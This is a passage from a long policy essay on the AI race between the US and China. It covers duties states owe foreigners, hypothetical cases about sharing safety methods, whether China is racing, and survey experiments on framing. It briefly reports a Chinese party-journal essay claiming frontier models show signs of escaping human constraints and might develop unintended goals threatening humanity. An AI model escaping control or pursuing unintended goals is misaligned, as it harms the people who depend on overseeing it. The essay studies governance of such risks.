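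Armin von Bogdandy and Dana Schmalz object that Benvenisti presents the world "in an overly uniform manner". They want the meaning of a state's sovereignty to depend partly on its own constitution. Benvenisti is wary of colonial powers' past claims to rule others for humanity's sake. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), he therefore stressed that foreigners should be able to speak for themselves, and quoted C. S. Lewis on how oppressive a tyranny can be when it is "sincerely exercised for the good of its victims". By this standard, a country that builds superintelligence for the good of mankind without asking anybody abroad is a poor trustee.

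The idea has gained some legal support. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" while discussing fairness between generations in an advisory opinion on climate change. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) argues that the opinion supports his theory in important respects, including the requirement that states consider others. But the opinion concerns greenhouse gases, and no court has applied the idea to AI.

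### Orland's safety method

Suppose the world has a billion people, 50 million of them in Orland. Orland leads in AI because its engineers have found a method for keeping advanced systems under control. Developers elsewhere lack the method, and one of their systems has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills 1 percent of people in every country. If Orland publishes the method, the chance falls to 5 percent, but Orland loses its lead. Its government thinks the extra danger this would create from Pell, a rival country, would be as bad as losing 40,000 citizens.

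On average, publishing would save 500,000 lives, 25,000 of them in Orland. A government that counted only its own citizens would keep the method secret, because 40,000 is more than 25,000, while one that counted everybody equally would publish.

A government that was partial to its citizens would probably publish too. Publishing would lose it a net equivalent of 15,000 citizens and save 475,000 foreigners, so it would have to value a citizen about 32 times as much as a foreigner before secrecy looked better. Miller does not weight people this way, and he would treat publishing as help, which leaves Orland some room to favour its own citizens, but secrecy would require a great deal of room. Cosmopolitans and moderate partialists can therefore give Orland the same advice even if they disagree about almost everything in theory.

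Goodin's view also favours publishing. If only one person on a beach can swim, the general duty to rescue becomes that person's duty. Orland is in the same position because only it has the method. Benvenisti would at least require Orland to weigh the lives abroad and listen to the people at risk. Because this is a potential catastrophe, Orland might also have to accept some loss, which other countries could reduce by guaranteeing Orland's security.

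The trustee argument is the main obstacle. The government Kennan describes may not give up its citizens' safety for the sake of foreigners, just as a lawyer may not give away a client's house. But the citizens could agree to it, as a client can tell a lawyer to settle for less. Their consent doesn't fully solve the problem, because those who voted against publishing would still face the extra danger.

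But if the danger comes from Orland's own systems and the remedy is to slow them down, the question is whether Orland may go on endangering others, rather than whether it must help them. The rules on rivers and factory fumes suggest that it may not. A real government that slows its own laboratories may therefore be meeting an obligation rather than being generous.

### Orland's test site

Suppose Orland has to test a dangerous system. It could do this at home or, without asking anybody, at a base off the coast of Quay, where an accident would mostly harm Quay. On average, using the base would save 1,000 lives in Orland and kill 3,000 people in Quay.

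A government would choose the base on these numbers only if it ignored foreigners or valued each one less than a third as much as a citizen. Miller's duty not to violate basic rights also counts against the base, as do Goodin's examples and Kennan's condition about other countries' security. Benvenisti would add that Quay should have had a say.

If the base would lead to only 800 deaths in Quay, cosmopolitans who want to save as many lives as possible would change their minds and approve, because the plan would now save 200 lives on balance. Cosmopolitans who think people have rights against being used in this way would still object. So would Miller, who defends partiality and yet in this case protects foreigners better than some cosmopolitans do.

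Racing, like the test site, puts outsiders at risk. When Orland speeds up because it fears Pell, it makes domination by Pell less likely but loss of control more likely, and Quay bears much of the added danger. Similarly, most of the people whom an American loss of control would kill are not American. Orland can argue that it is defending itself against Pell, but it can't say the same about Quay, which has not threatened anyone.

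Supporters of racing have two good replies. States constantly impose small risks on one another through air traffic, power stations and ordinary research, so a rule against creating any risk would forbid almost everything. Supporters may also argue that Orland's race protects Quay too, because Quay would be worse off if Pell dominated. The strength of that reply depends on how likely Pell's dominance is and how bad it would be for Quay, which Quay's people may judge differently from Orland's.

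### When everyone could die

Miller, Morgenthau and Beitz would all have reason to oppose building an AI system that was certain to kill everybody, because it would kill the citizens a government is meant to protect. A large enough risk of extinction would give them much the same reason.

When the risk is smaller, the national interest can conflict with humanity's. Suppose Orland's government values its lead as much as 2 million of its citizens' lives, and giving up the lead would reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. That would save an average of 500,000 people in Orland and 10 million worldwide. A government that counted only its citizens would keep the lead unless giving it up reduced the risk by more than 4 points (2 million out of 50 million). If it counted everyone, a reduction of more than 0.2 points would be enough. Between those figures, the two interests conflict,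 even though the disaster would kill everyone.

The gap is twentyfold because Orland has a twentieth of the world's people. The same reasoning would give a gap of about 25 times for the United States, with some 4 percent of the world's population, and about 6 times for China, with some 17 percent. In practice the gaps may be smaller, since a country's allies could also lose if it gave up its lead. Self-interest can justify some restraint when a danger is shared, but morality still matters because concern for everybody can justify a good deal more.

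Conflict also remains if a government fears its rival's rule as much as death, or more. That view, summed up in the slogan "Better dead than Red", would justify a very dangerous race. Morgenthau's principle counts against it, which is surprising from a realist. A person may choose death over life under a dictatorship, but a state has no right to make that choice for the people in its care, still less for foreigners. Extinction is also permanent, while a dictatorship may end.

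Aschenbrenner would answer that a dictatorship with superintelligence would rule everyone and might never end. If he is right, a cosmopolitan might also want the democracies to win. Caring equally about everyone requires a government to count the harm to people abroad, but it does not settle how to compare a small chance of extinction with a larger chance of permanent tyranny. The signatories in 1955 faced a similar choice. They admitted that most of them were "not neutral in feeling" between East and West, but they still thought that war must not decide the issue.

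### If states cannot comply

Many philosophers hold that people are obliged to do only what they can. If anarchy really makes restraint impossible, there is no point in blaming states for racing. Kennan came close to this view when he wrote about other governments' misdeeds, "Without the power to compel change, there is no responsibility for its absence."

That excuses Orland for failing to stop Pell, but not for its own conduct, where Kennan thought power and responsibility went together. Governments often call something impossible when it would only be costly or unpopular. OpenAI's pauses show that a company, at least, can stop for a few weeks without a guarantee from its rivals. And if a government could have worked on ways to check its rival's promises but chose not to, the lack of such checks is not a complete excuse.

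Morgenthau knew that governments often fell short of the rational foreign policy he recommended, and he did not think this refuted him. Likewise, a moral standard is not refuted when states fail to meet it. Miller does warn that, in practice, people may give up trying to meet standards that are far too high. That is a reason to begin with duties that states could plausibly accept.

One state may also be unable to achieve alone what several could achieve together. Orland has no duty to hold back alone if Pell would then win the race and the world would be in just as much danger. It may still have a duty to hold back if Pell will too, and to help make it possible for both to do so. Goodin thought that when a task is too big for one person, one of that person's more important duties is to organise political action so that the community does it. States could have the same duty towards one another.

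Benvenisti's minimal duties remain even if the attempt fails. The American and Chinese governments could each ask other governments what risks they are willing to accept from its country's AI, without slowing down. Whether they owe the world more depends partly on what each would do if the other held back, and Americans disagree about whether China is racing at all.

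## Is China racing, and who says it is?

China is plainly trying to catch up with the United States in AI. But it is racing only if it is hurrying because its leaders believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first will decide everybody's future. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks Americans largely made up the story that China is racing in this sense. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), his paper, which Amadori and colleagues quote, argues that the story began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one.

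Ó hÉigeartaigh reasons that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He found that the strong version of the race story was promoted almost only in the West and did not match how people in China described their own aims. The race to AGI that did exist was mostly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues quote him calling the story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

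He had worried about such talk for years. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, but granted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's ambition to lead the world in AI. In April 2026 he, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim wrote *When the chips are down*, about how the technology industry had used the story of a race. Liu covered much of the same history for a general audience in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

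### How the story spread

The claim that China is racing began with a real plan, published by China's State Council in 2017, to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Sam Altman spoke to American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

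Other companies also found it useful to warn about Chinese competition. Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

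In 2021 a federal commission chaired by Eric Schmidt and including many industry insiders reported that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition. It recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI, work more closely with AI companies and tighten controls on chip-making equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked on the commission, was later one of several White House advisers who helped establish the chip controls of October 2022.

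At that point most of the argument was still about industry and weapons. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the idea spread in Washington that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely in *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race*, objected that the commission had offered no good evidence that China was racing to AGI.

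American officials have since used the idea of a race to argue for opposite policies. Biden's officials argued for keeping chips from China, while David Sacks, as Trump's AI czar, argued for selling them so that Chinese AI would run on American hardware. Another Trump adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Liu there was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

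### An argument against rules

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though not necessarily because of the argument about China.

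In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the measure did not become law. Lawfare quotes an advertisement for the moratorium that said "we can't let China get the upper hand". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

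Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, sets aside the question of whether there is a race. He asks whether dropping the rules would make a racing country safer, which depends on three assumptions:

1. The speed a country gains by dropping rules gives it a lasting lead.
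2. Safety rules slow innovation down a lot.
3. The lead is worth more to national security than the protection the country gives up.

Abiri counters the first claim with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. The three-month time lag supports his point better, since that is a short lead. Believers in an intelligence explosion would reply that a few months might be enough.

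His evidence on the second assumption is weaker. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which one review found generally have small effects on competitiveness. Rules requiring cleaner car engines are a poor guide to rules that might stop a training run. OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 were costly.

Abiri is most persuasive on the third. If a country stops checking orders for synthetic DNA or testing whether models can help make biological weapons, that country becomes easier for anyone to attack, whoever is ahead. Those rules would be worth having even if China had none. He goes too far when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of AGI that nobody can control, which is only a possibility. His argument also doesn't count against people like Amodei, who want both an American win and strict rules.

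### Who gains from the story

Companies can gain contracts, public money and lighter regulation from the claim that China is racing, and politicians gain a simple story. Soon after Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund of the same name. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

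Some people who fear AI have also helped to spread the story that China is racing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that warnings about extinction make AI seem all-powerful, which reinforces the idea that America must keep it from China. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the think tanks that influenced Biden's AI policy. Liu discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder, so she had little to gain by mentioning its role.

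But people can sincerely hold beliefs that they profit from. Amodei benefits when Chinese competitors cannot buy chips, yet in September 2026 he asked American developers, including his own company, to slow down. People who deny that there is a race can have interests too, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Beijing would be glad if Washington relaxed. Because people on both sides have interests, judging whether China is racing requires evidence of what China is doing.

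### What China's plans and spending show

China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get AI into factories, services and other parts of the economy. Its most urgent goals are to boost growth and cope with an ageing, shrinking population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 goes a little further and says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But the Chinese term for AGI suggests general-purpose AI, a tool with many uses, more than a machine that equals people at everything.

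Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the Chinese Communist Party has long judged AI by how well it would serve the party's economic, political and social aims over the next five years. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These inventions changed the world, but the first country to use each one did not gain permanent control over the others.

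Spending also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Liu considers necessary for any serious state project to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues also see less secrecy than there was in the race for nuclear weapons.

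Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Chinese companies might spend far more if they could buy more advanced chips, and a government that was racing in secret would keep the word "superintelligence" out of its published plans. Opinions among Chinese scientists also vary. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, wants to build AGI but doubts that bigger language models will lead to it. He thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

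There is also evidence that China is racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. They could still start an intelligence explosion without expecting it.

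According to the Atlantic Council, the Chinese government sees AI as a driver of "comprehensive national power" and is putting it into surveillance and the armed forces as well as consumer products. In 2025, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney expected China to push harder for a "closed-loop AI stack", in which it would make everything itself, from chips to software. China has reportedly advised leading AI researchers and executives not to travel to the United States, partly because it feared they would reveal secrets.

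Some of these facts would be true whether or not China was racing. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that China's leaders are racing to superintelligence. If they are, she is 90 percent sure that they would want home-made chips. If they are not, she is still 80 percent sure that they would, because American controls have made foreign chips unreliable. Learning that China is building a chip industry should raise her estimate only to about 33 percent:

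(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

Now suppose she learns instead that there is no visible sign of the state pooling its computing power. She thinks the chance of seeing no sign is 95 percent if China is not racing and 40 percent if it is, since China might hide the project. Her estimate that China is racing should fall to about 15 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the lack of a visible project is stronger evidence than the chip factories.

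China's strong open models may be evidence that it is not racing to superintelligence. A government that expected superintelligence to give its owner control of the world would be unlikely to let its best companies publish models that the US military could download. Releasing open weights makes more sense as a way for a country that is behind to win customers and influence, although Beijing could decide to keep future models secret.

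The public evidence therefore fits hard competition better than a race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached a similar view in 2025, as did Rendall and colleagues in October 2026. Outsiders know little about what Xi believes in private, and his views could change faster than a five-year plan does.

### A warning in the party's journal

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") under the name Qing Yuan. Most of the essay concerns familiar problems such as faked recordings of politicians, attacks on city water and power systems, and military software that leaves commanders less time to think. Qing Yuan (2026) then describes something "more alarming": frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and in an intelligence explosion AI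 might develop goals that people did not intend, and might even threaten human survival.

Sheehan considers this the strongest language about a threat to humanity's existence in such an authoritative Chinese publication. China's official safety framework had already named loss of control as a risk in September 2026, as the French AI governance specialist Nicolas Miailhe pointed out in an interview with Zhang Yong (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("If AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). On 27 November, the journal's website published parts of the essay as shorter articles, and the one on AI's dangers repeated the warning about human survival.

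However, the essay may not signal a new policy. According to the LessWrong post, some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and Qing Yuan does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress in AI.

If China's leaders share Qing Yuan's fear of losing control of superintelligence, they have a reason not to hurry towards it. But the idea of an intelligence explosion also convinced many Americans that being first would be decisive, and Chinese officials who accept the idea could reach the same conclusion. Qing Yuan instead concludes that no country can handle these dangers alone.

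### Speaking for humanity

Chinese state media usually present AI as a matter for all mankind. Qing Yuan ties AI governance to the common welfare of humanity and wants humanity's common values to shape it. Elsewhere in the essay it reissued, *Qiushi* opposes countries putting their own security above that of others and calls on readers to stand "on the right side of history". A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, observes that America, Europe and China each describe AI's risks in ways that suit them. China's version, that AI safety is a global public good, challenges Western dominance.

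The essay in *Qiushi* is propaganda by the definition used here, since a ruling party published it to shape opinion for a political purpose. The American advertisements against AI regulation were propaganda too. That does not make either false. AI's dangers do cross borders, and poor countries have good reason to fear being left out.

Chinese writers often reveal more by what they leave out. Qing Yuan blames unnamed "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, and mentions that criminals use open-source tools, but doesn't mention that the strongest open models are Chinese. In a commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (2026) treats the Hugging Face incident as proof that America neglects safety. Zhong Yan takes the danger seriously and reports the views of people who think it is exaggerated, but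 also faults Europe for regulating too much, which makes China look like the sensible country in the middle.

Chinese commentators also describe a race, and they are proud of their country's place in it. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"), lists the tests in which Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 beat American models and writes of an escalating "model race". Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race story is almost entirely American therefore needs qualifying. But Zhou Li presents AI as one of the heights that every major country wants to occupy, a much weaker claim than that the first to reach superintelligence will rule the rest.

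A claim to speak for humanity is easier to believe when the speaker gives something up. Qing Yuan proposes that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be a practical way to build trust, but China would give up very little. If Beijing applied to itself its own rule about other countries' security, it would have to consider the harm an open-weight model could do to a hospital abroad before letting a Chinese company publish it.

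American critics accuse China of interfering in the US debate over AI. In 2026 Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at an event in the Capitol with two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a policy group, then claimed that Chinese propaganda was "running a co-ordinated push to convince Americans to stop building data centers". He said that politicians who wanted more regulation were falling for it.

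Kelly's group is funded by Meta, which builds data centres, so it has an interest of its own. Testing his charge would require tracing accounts or money back to the Chinese government. Even that would not show that China created the opposition, since a foreign government can amplify complaints people already have. An argument for regulating AI is also no weaker just because Beijing would like Americans to hear it.

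### How a false belief could come true

A false belief that China is racing could make China race. In Orland and Pell's stag hunt, each country would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Suppose Pell has no intention of racing, but Orland's leaders think there is only a 10 percent chance that it will hold back. That is below the 18 percent they need to hold back themselves, so Orland races. Pell can now get −10 by holding back or −8.5 by racing, so it races too. Orland's leaders will say that they were right about Pell, although Pell raced only because Orland did.

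Something like this may already have begun. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by stating that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant told her that it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American attempts to slow Chinese AI lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait.

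The belief can change America too. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the European think tank CERRE, finds that the US government has moved closer to the Chinese model by asserting state influence over the whole AI industry, mainly in the name of winning the race. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a sign that America is racing. But the United States has not been consistent either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government trying above all to beat China to superintelligence would be unlikely to do.

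Signs that China had started to race would include the state taking over the largest data centres for a single project, stopping companies from publishing their best models, spending far more on AI than customers could repay, or waiving safety rules to move faster. None of these would be proof on its own, since a government might also keep a dangerous model secret for safety reasons.

It would be harder to tell whether American talk had caused the change. If Aschenbrenner is right that the technology itself will alert Beijing, China should speed up after jumps in AI capabilities, even when Washington is conciliatory. If American talk is the cause, China should speed up after American speeches and restrictions, and Chinese officials should cite them when they argue among themselves. Timing can mislead, though, because China was already subsidising its chip industry before the 2022 export controls.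 The best evidence would be records of the officials' arguments, which outsiders are unlikely to see until long after the decision.

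## What national framing and propaganda do to support for cooperation

American voters hear far more of their own country's talk about an AI race than officials in Beijing do. If that talk makes voters less willing to accept a deal with China, it limits what a president can agree to, however China's leaders interpret it. Researchers have rarely tested whether talk about AI has this effect. One American experiment compared messages about an arms race with China, but much of the other evidence comes from trade, territorial disputes and games played for small sums of money.

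### How framing could work

Framing can make a threat seem larger. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer quotes an essay against safety rules in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", ranking it above loss of control. Fear of losing makes restraint harder even for people who also fear AI, as it did for Orland's leaders once they feared being left behind.

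National framing can also make any gain for China look like a loss for America. The word "race" encourages this view, because a race has one winner. People who think this way would reject a joint slowdown that made both countries safer if it helped China more, as Grieco expected states to do.

Framing can also make compromise look disloyal. After Bernie Sanders appeared at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The accusation had no bearing on whether his proposals would work, but it made them politically riskier to put forward. Such accusations could leave no politician willing to suggest an agreement that voters might accept.

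Finally, national framing can signal hostility to the other side's officials. The Chinese participant in Shanghai who complained about Trump's AI Action Plan was describing this effect. Anyone in Beijing who argues for guardrails has to convince colleagues that America will not take advantage of them, and those colleagues can easily reply by pointing to the plan's opening line about "global dominance". The only evidence for this effect is that participant's remark, relayed by Samm Sacks. But opinion polls would not detect the effect, and a few influential readers would be enough for it to matter.

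### Three messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans and tested whether short messages changed their views. Everyone first read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars. A control group read nothing else. Three other groups each read one further message, and the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the full wording:

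- **National advantage.** Some military and industry leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior security official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **Danger of war.** The two countries may rush to use military AI that they cannot understand or control, and so cause a catastrophe. Elon Musk warns of a third world war.
- **Common humanity.** This message repeats the same warning about military AI but replaces Musk with Stephen Hawking, who says AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers can also create it "for the good of the world".

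Respondents then judged whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table shows the percentage who agreed and disagreed with each policy. The rest were neutral or did not know.

| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
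|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49 | 14 | 49 | 16 |
| National advantage | 48 | 17 | 46 | 19 |
| Danger of war | 46 | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| Common humanity | 50 | 13 | 51 | 15 |

Only the message about war had an effect clearly beyond chance, and it reduced support for military investment without raising support for cooperation. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on this experiment, reports that agreement with the investment policy fell by 27 percent. In percentage points, however, the share who agreed fell by 3 and the share who disagreed rose by 6. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average answer among people with an opinion fell from about 0.6 to 0.4.

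Oddly, the common humanity message had no such effect, even though it contained the same warning. Hawking's hopeful ending may have softened the warning, or Musk may have been more persuasive. Either result could also be due to chance.

The national message did not detectably reduce support for cooperation, but this is weak evidence that national framing is harmless. With about 500 people in each group, chance could produce differences of up to six points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real three-point drop. The control group also read about an arms race, so no group saw AI described without one. The survey took place before ChatGPT was released, when most people had heard much less about AI.

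Many respondents saw no conflict between military investment and cooperation. The correlation between support for the two was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the correlation was −0.12 among respondents who had read about war, which is still very weak. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that future messages should explain that military investment can make cooperation less likely.

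The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund funded the research along with Good Ventures, a foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who also backs Open Philanthropy. Both funders would probably have welcomed evidence that appeals to common humanity work, so the finding that this one didn't is easier to trust.

### National gain and joint gain

Experiments on trade give a clearer picture of zero-sum thinking. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) told 2,350 Americans about a trade policy and varied its effect on jobs. In one version America gained jobs and its trading partner lost them, in another the reverse happened, and in the third both countries gained jobs.

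Americans' support for a policy was 69 percent higher when their country gained from it than when it lost. Only 22 percent supported a policy that would cost one American job and create 1,000 abroad. Orland's government needed to value a citizen about 32 times as much as a foreigner to justify keeping its safety method secret. Most of the Americans favoured their compatriots by far more than that, although they were weighing jobs and not lives.

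But on average they did not want the other country to lose. On a four-point scale, support averaged 2.78 and 2.74 in the two versions where America gained, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people did prefer the other country to lose, mainly those who already saw trade as a competition. An agreement that makes both countries safer from AI could therefore be popular in America if voters believe America gains and do not think of AI as a contest.

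It is harder to say whether talk of a contest creates zero-sum thinking, because Mutz and Kim measured that attitude months beforehand and did not try to change it. Their respondents' comments offer a clue. When respondents read that both countries gained, 23 percent of comments favoured Americans or disparaged foreigners. The share was 35 percent when America gained and its partner lost, and 53 percent when America lost. One respondent wrote "AMERICA FIRST!!!" in 2013, well before Trump's first campaign. Respondents were randomly assigned an outcome to read about, so the described outcome caused the difference in these percentages.

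Not every public is indifferent to a partner country's gains. Political Science Now's *How Much Is One American Worth* reports that Mutz and a colleague, Lee, ran a similar comparison in Canada and found that Canadians preferred the policy that helped both countries to the one that helped only Canada.

Some favouritism towards compatriots seems to exist everywhere. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* describes a prisoner's dilemma that 18,411 people played with compatriots, foreigners and partners of unknown nationality. In every country people cooperated more with compatriots, to a similar degree, and it made no difference whether others could see their choices. National propaganda differs greatly among these countries, so it probably does not explain most of this favouritism. But governments and companies can appeal to a preference that people already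 have.

### Local, national and world funds

People can also favour the world over their own town when the world fund pays more. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) reports experiments in which about 200 adults in each of six countries (the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran) received 10 tokens worth about 50 cents each. In one round, they could keep the tokens or put them in a local fund or a world fund.

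The researchers doubled the local fund and divided it among four people from the same place. They tripled the world fund and divided it among twelve people, four from each of three countries. A player got back 1 for each token kept, 0.5 for each given to the local fund and 0.25 for each given to the world fund. Each player ended up with 10 if everyone kept their tokens, 20 if everyone gave them to the local fund and 30 if everyone gave them to the world fund. Selfish players would keep everything, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and players loyal only to their town would give everything to the local fund. In another round, a national fund replaced the world fund.

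People who identified strongly with the world as a whole gave more to all three funds, including the local one. After the researchers controlled for other loyalties, people who identified strongly with their nation tended to give less, particularly to the local fund. These are correlations, and generous people may be more willing to say they feel close to everyone.

Players who identified with the world also expected others to give more, but they overestimated what others would give at the world level. In a stag hunt, people's willingness to hold back depends on what they expect of others, so a population of cosmopolitans might cooperate more easily but also be easier to exploit. The players didn't know which foreign countries were involved, so we can't tell from the game how Americans would treat a fund shared with China.

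*Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* reports on experiments with more than 11,000 people in the United States, China and four other Asian societies. It finds that a global outlook can overcome favouritism towards compatriots, so there are people in both of the main AI rivals whose global outlook outweighs that favouritism.

Incentives affect cooperation, as does identity. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* describes a game that 1,401 people played online. Players gave less to a global fund when there was also a local one, but a larger reward for global cooperation brought their contributions back. Their identities also changed as they played, and they did not need to feel like world citizens before they began to cooperate. This is encouraging for governments that hope to start with small agreements.

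### Propaganda and the Chinese public

Chinese leaders care about public approval even though they do not face competitive elections. For *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents approved less of a government that did nothing after explicitly threatening force, a loss that political scientists call an audience cost. But vague threats raised approval even when the government did not act on them, so a government can use tough language and still avoid conflict.

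Propaganda also raised approval when it recalled injustices that China had suffered at the hands of foreign powers, or when it justified restraint now by promising success later. A government could use similar propaganda to make an agreement on AI popular. Xi might, for instance, present a joint slowdown as a way to give Chinese industry more time, though that would do little to reassure the US government.

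Frances Yaping Wang found something similar in real disputes when she studied 19 diplomatic crises over territory for *The Dog That Barks* (University of Notre Dame, 2018). When an international tribunal ruled in 2016 on the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea, Beijing used a loud media campaign to calm an angry public and prepare it for a moderate policy. So fierce coverage in Chinese newspapers does not always mean a fierce policy will follow.

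Li and Chen (2018) questioned 5,375 Chinese adults and found that empty threats and broken commitments substantially reduced approval of the government, because people worried about the country's reputation. This might help an AI agreement last if Beijing had publicly promised to keep it. It would also make a public promise to lead the world in AI by 2030 harder to abandon.

All these experiments measure what one message adds to years of earlier messages. Shen and Huang conclude in *Framing Foreign Aid* that sustained state propaganda shapes the views people in China start with, which leaves less for a single message to change. A weak result in an experiment may mean that propaganda doesn't work, or that earlier propaganda has already changed people's views. The same problem may arise with American respondents who have heard about the AI race for years, though they hear from more competing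 voices.

### What people want now

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations. Each aimed at either safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

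Overall, people preferred safety by 12 percentage points. They preferred international to national rules by only about 3 points, and that preference came from respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while Americans had no clear preference.

National framing might explain why the two leading AI powers differ from the other countries, but there are other explanations. People in a leading country may reasonably think they have more to lose from sharing control. Chinese respondents may also trust their own government more than foreign ones, or feel safer saying so. Americans were not hostile to international rules, since they did not favor national rules more strongly than international ones. Across the seven countries, support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare.

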